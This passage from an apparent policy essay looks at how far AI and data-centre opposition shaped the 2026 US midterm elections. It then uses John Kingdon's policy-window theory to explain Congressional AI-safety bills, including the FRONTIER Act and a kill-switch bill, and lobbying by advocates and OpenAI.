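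The exit polls need the same caution. NBC's grouped AI with data centres, so the 56 percent of voters who cited them may not all have had AI in mind. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* notes that more people named corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement, and says it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results for Congress. The center has reason to want a mandate on AI, which makes its doubts somewhat more credible.

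Other polls explain the election quite well without AI. In a survey of about 80,000 voters, most put the economy or the state of democracy first, and about four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). CBS's exit poll did find that most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed them and still mainly voted Republican. Democrats may also have come to dislike data centres because their party campaigned against them.

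Local ballots give clearer evidence, but only about data centres. Of 45 votes on data centres with complete counts, 44 went in favour of restrictions or against new projects. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) objects that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. That weakens any claim about the whole country, though the results were still very one-sided. These voters were deciding about noise, land and electricity bills, and hardly any of them can have seen their vote as a way to control superintelligence.

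Politicians may draw a stronger lesson from the election than the polls justify, and a belief that AI decided it could move Congress even if the belief is false. In October, Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, predicted that if Sherrod Brown won in Ohio and Greg Abbott lost in Texas, everybody in politics would conclude that the revolt against AI and data centres was real (Broadband Breakfast, *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI*, 2026). Brown won and Abbott lost. Another panellist, Evan Swarztrauber, thought that losing the Senate could push Republicans towards tougher bills.

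Incoming House members include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a major state law on AI, according to NDTV Profit. In November, Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides launched a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which already has more than two dozen House members, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Kingdon's open window

The political scientist John Kingdon had a theory about moments like this. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials, congressional aides and lobbyists who worked on health and transport, and asked why a subject gets serious attention in one year and none in the year before. He concluded that three things develop more or less separately:

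1. Problems come to officials' notice through a crisis, a set of figures or complaints.
2. Specialists work out proposals, and spend years getting people used to them. Kingdon called this "softening up".
3. Politics changes, with an election, a new official or a shift in the public mood.

A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics change. People who already have a proposal then present it as the solution. They need to act quickly because the window usually closes within months, as officials turn to something else or feel they have dealt with the matter.

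On this theory, advocates and events both matter, because events determine when Congress pays attention and the bills it can take up then depend on earlier work. The FRONTIER Act fits this theory. Its sponsors already had a draft that advocates had commented on, so they could introduce the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure (as dated by The Stanford Review). No office could have written that bill in two days. Lieu introduced his kill-switch bill the same day and cited the breach in his press release. Aides could perhaps have written that one in two days, since it is much simpler.

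September fits less well with the idea that years of briefings had made members receptive, because more of them should then have backed an existing bill. Some did, but others suggested special sessions, select committees and agencies that nobody had yet described in detail, and Solender put Congress at the "concepts of a plan" stage. The politics were also against a law, since Johnson and Trump both resisted one and the House had four working days left before the election. Advocates had a problem to point to and several proposals, but they got nothing through Congress that autumn.

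Opponents and companies can also use a policy window. The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it. OpenAI had its own proposals and many more lobbyists than ControlAI.

Kingdon's theory can fit almost any outcome, which weakens it as an explanation. If Congress passes a law next year, the theory's supporters can say the window was open, and if it doesn't, they can say the politics weren't ready. Tracking who sponsors bills would be more informative. If softening up matters, members who heard from advocates before July should be more likely than similar colleagues to sponsor a catastrophic-risk bill in 2027. If events explain nearly all of the change in Congress, the two groups should sponsor such bills at similar rates. ControlAI and other groups know whom they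 met and could publish the names so that someone could check.

The election removed one obstacle but also gave the new majority plenty of other work. Hakeem Jeffries promised in September that AI would be a priority. After the election, he told CBS that Americans would be angry if Congress did nothing for two years, and he listed affordability, health care and immigration (*Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*, CBS News).
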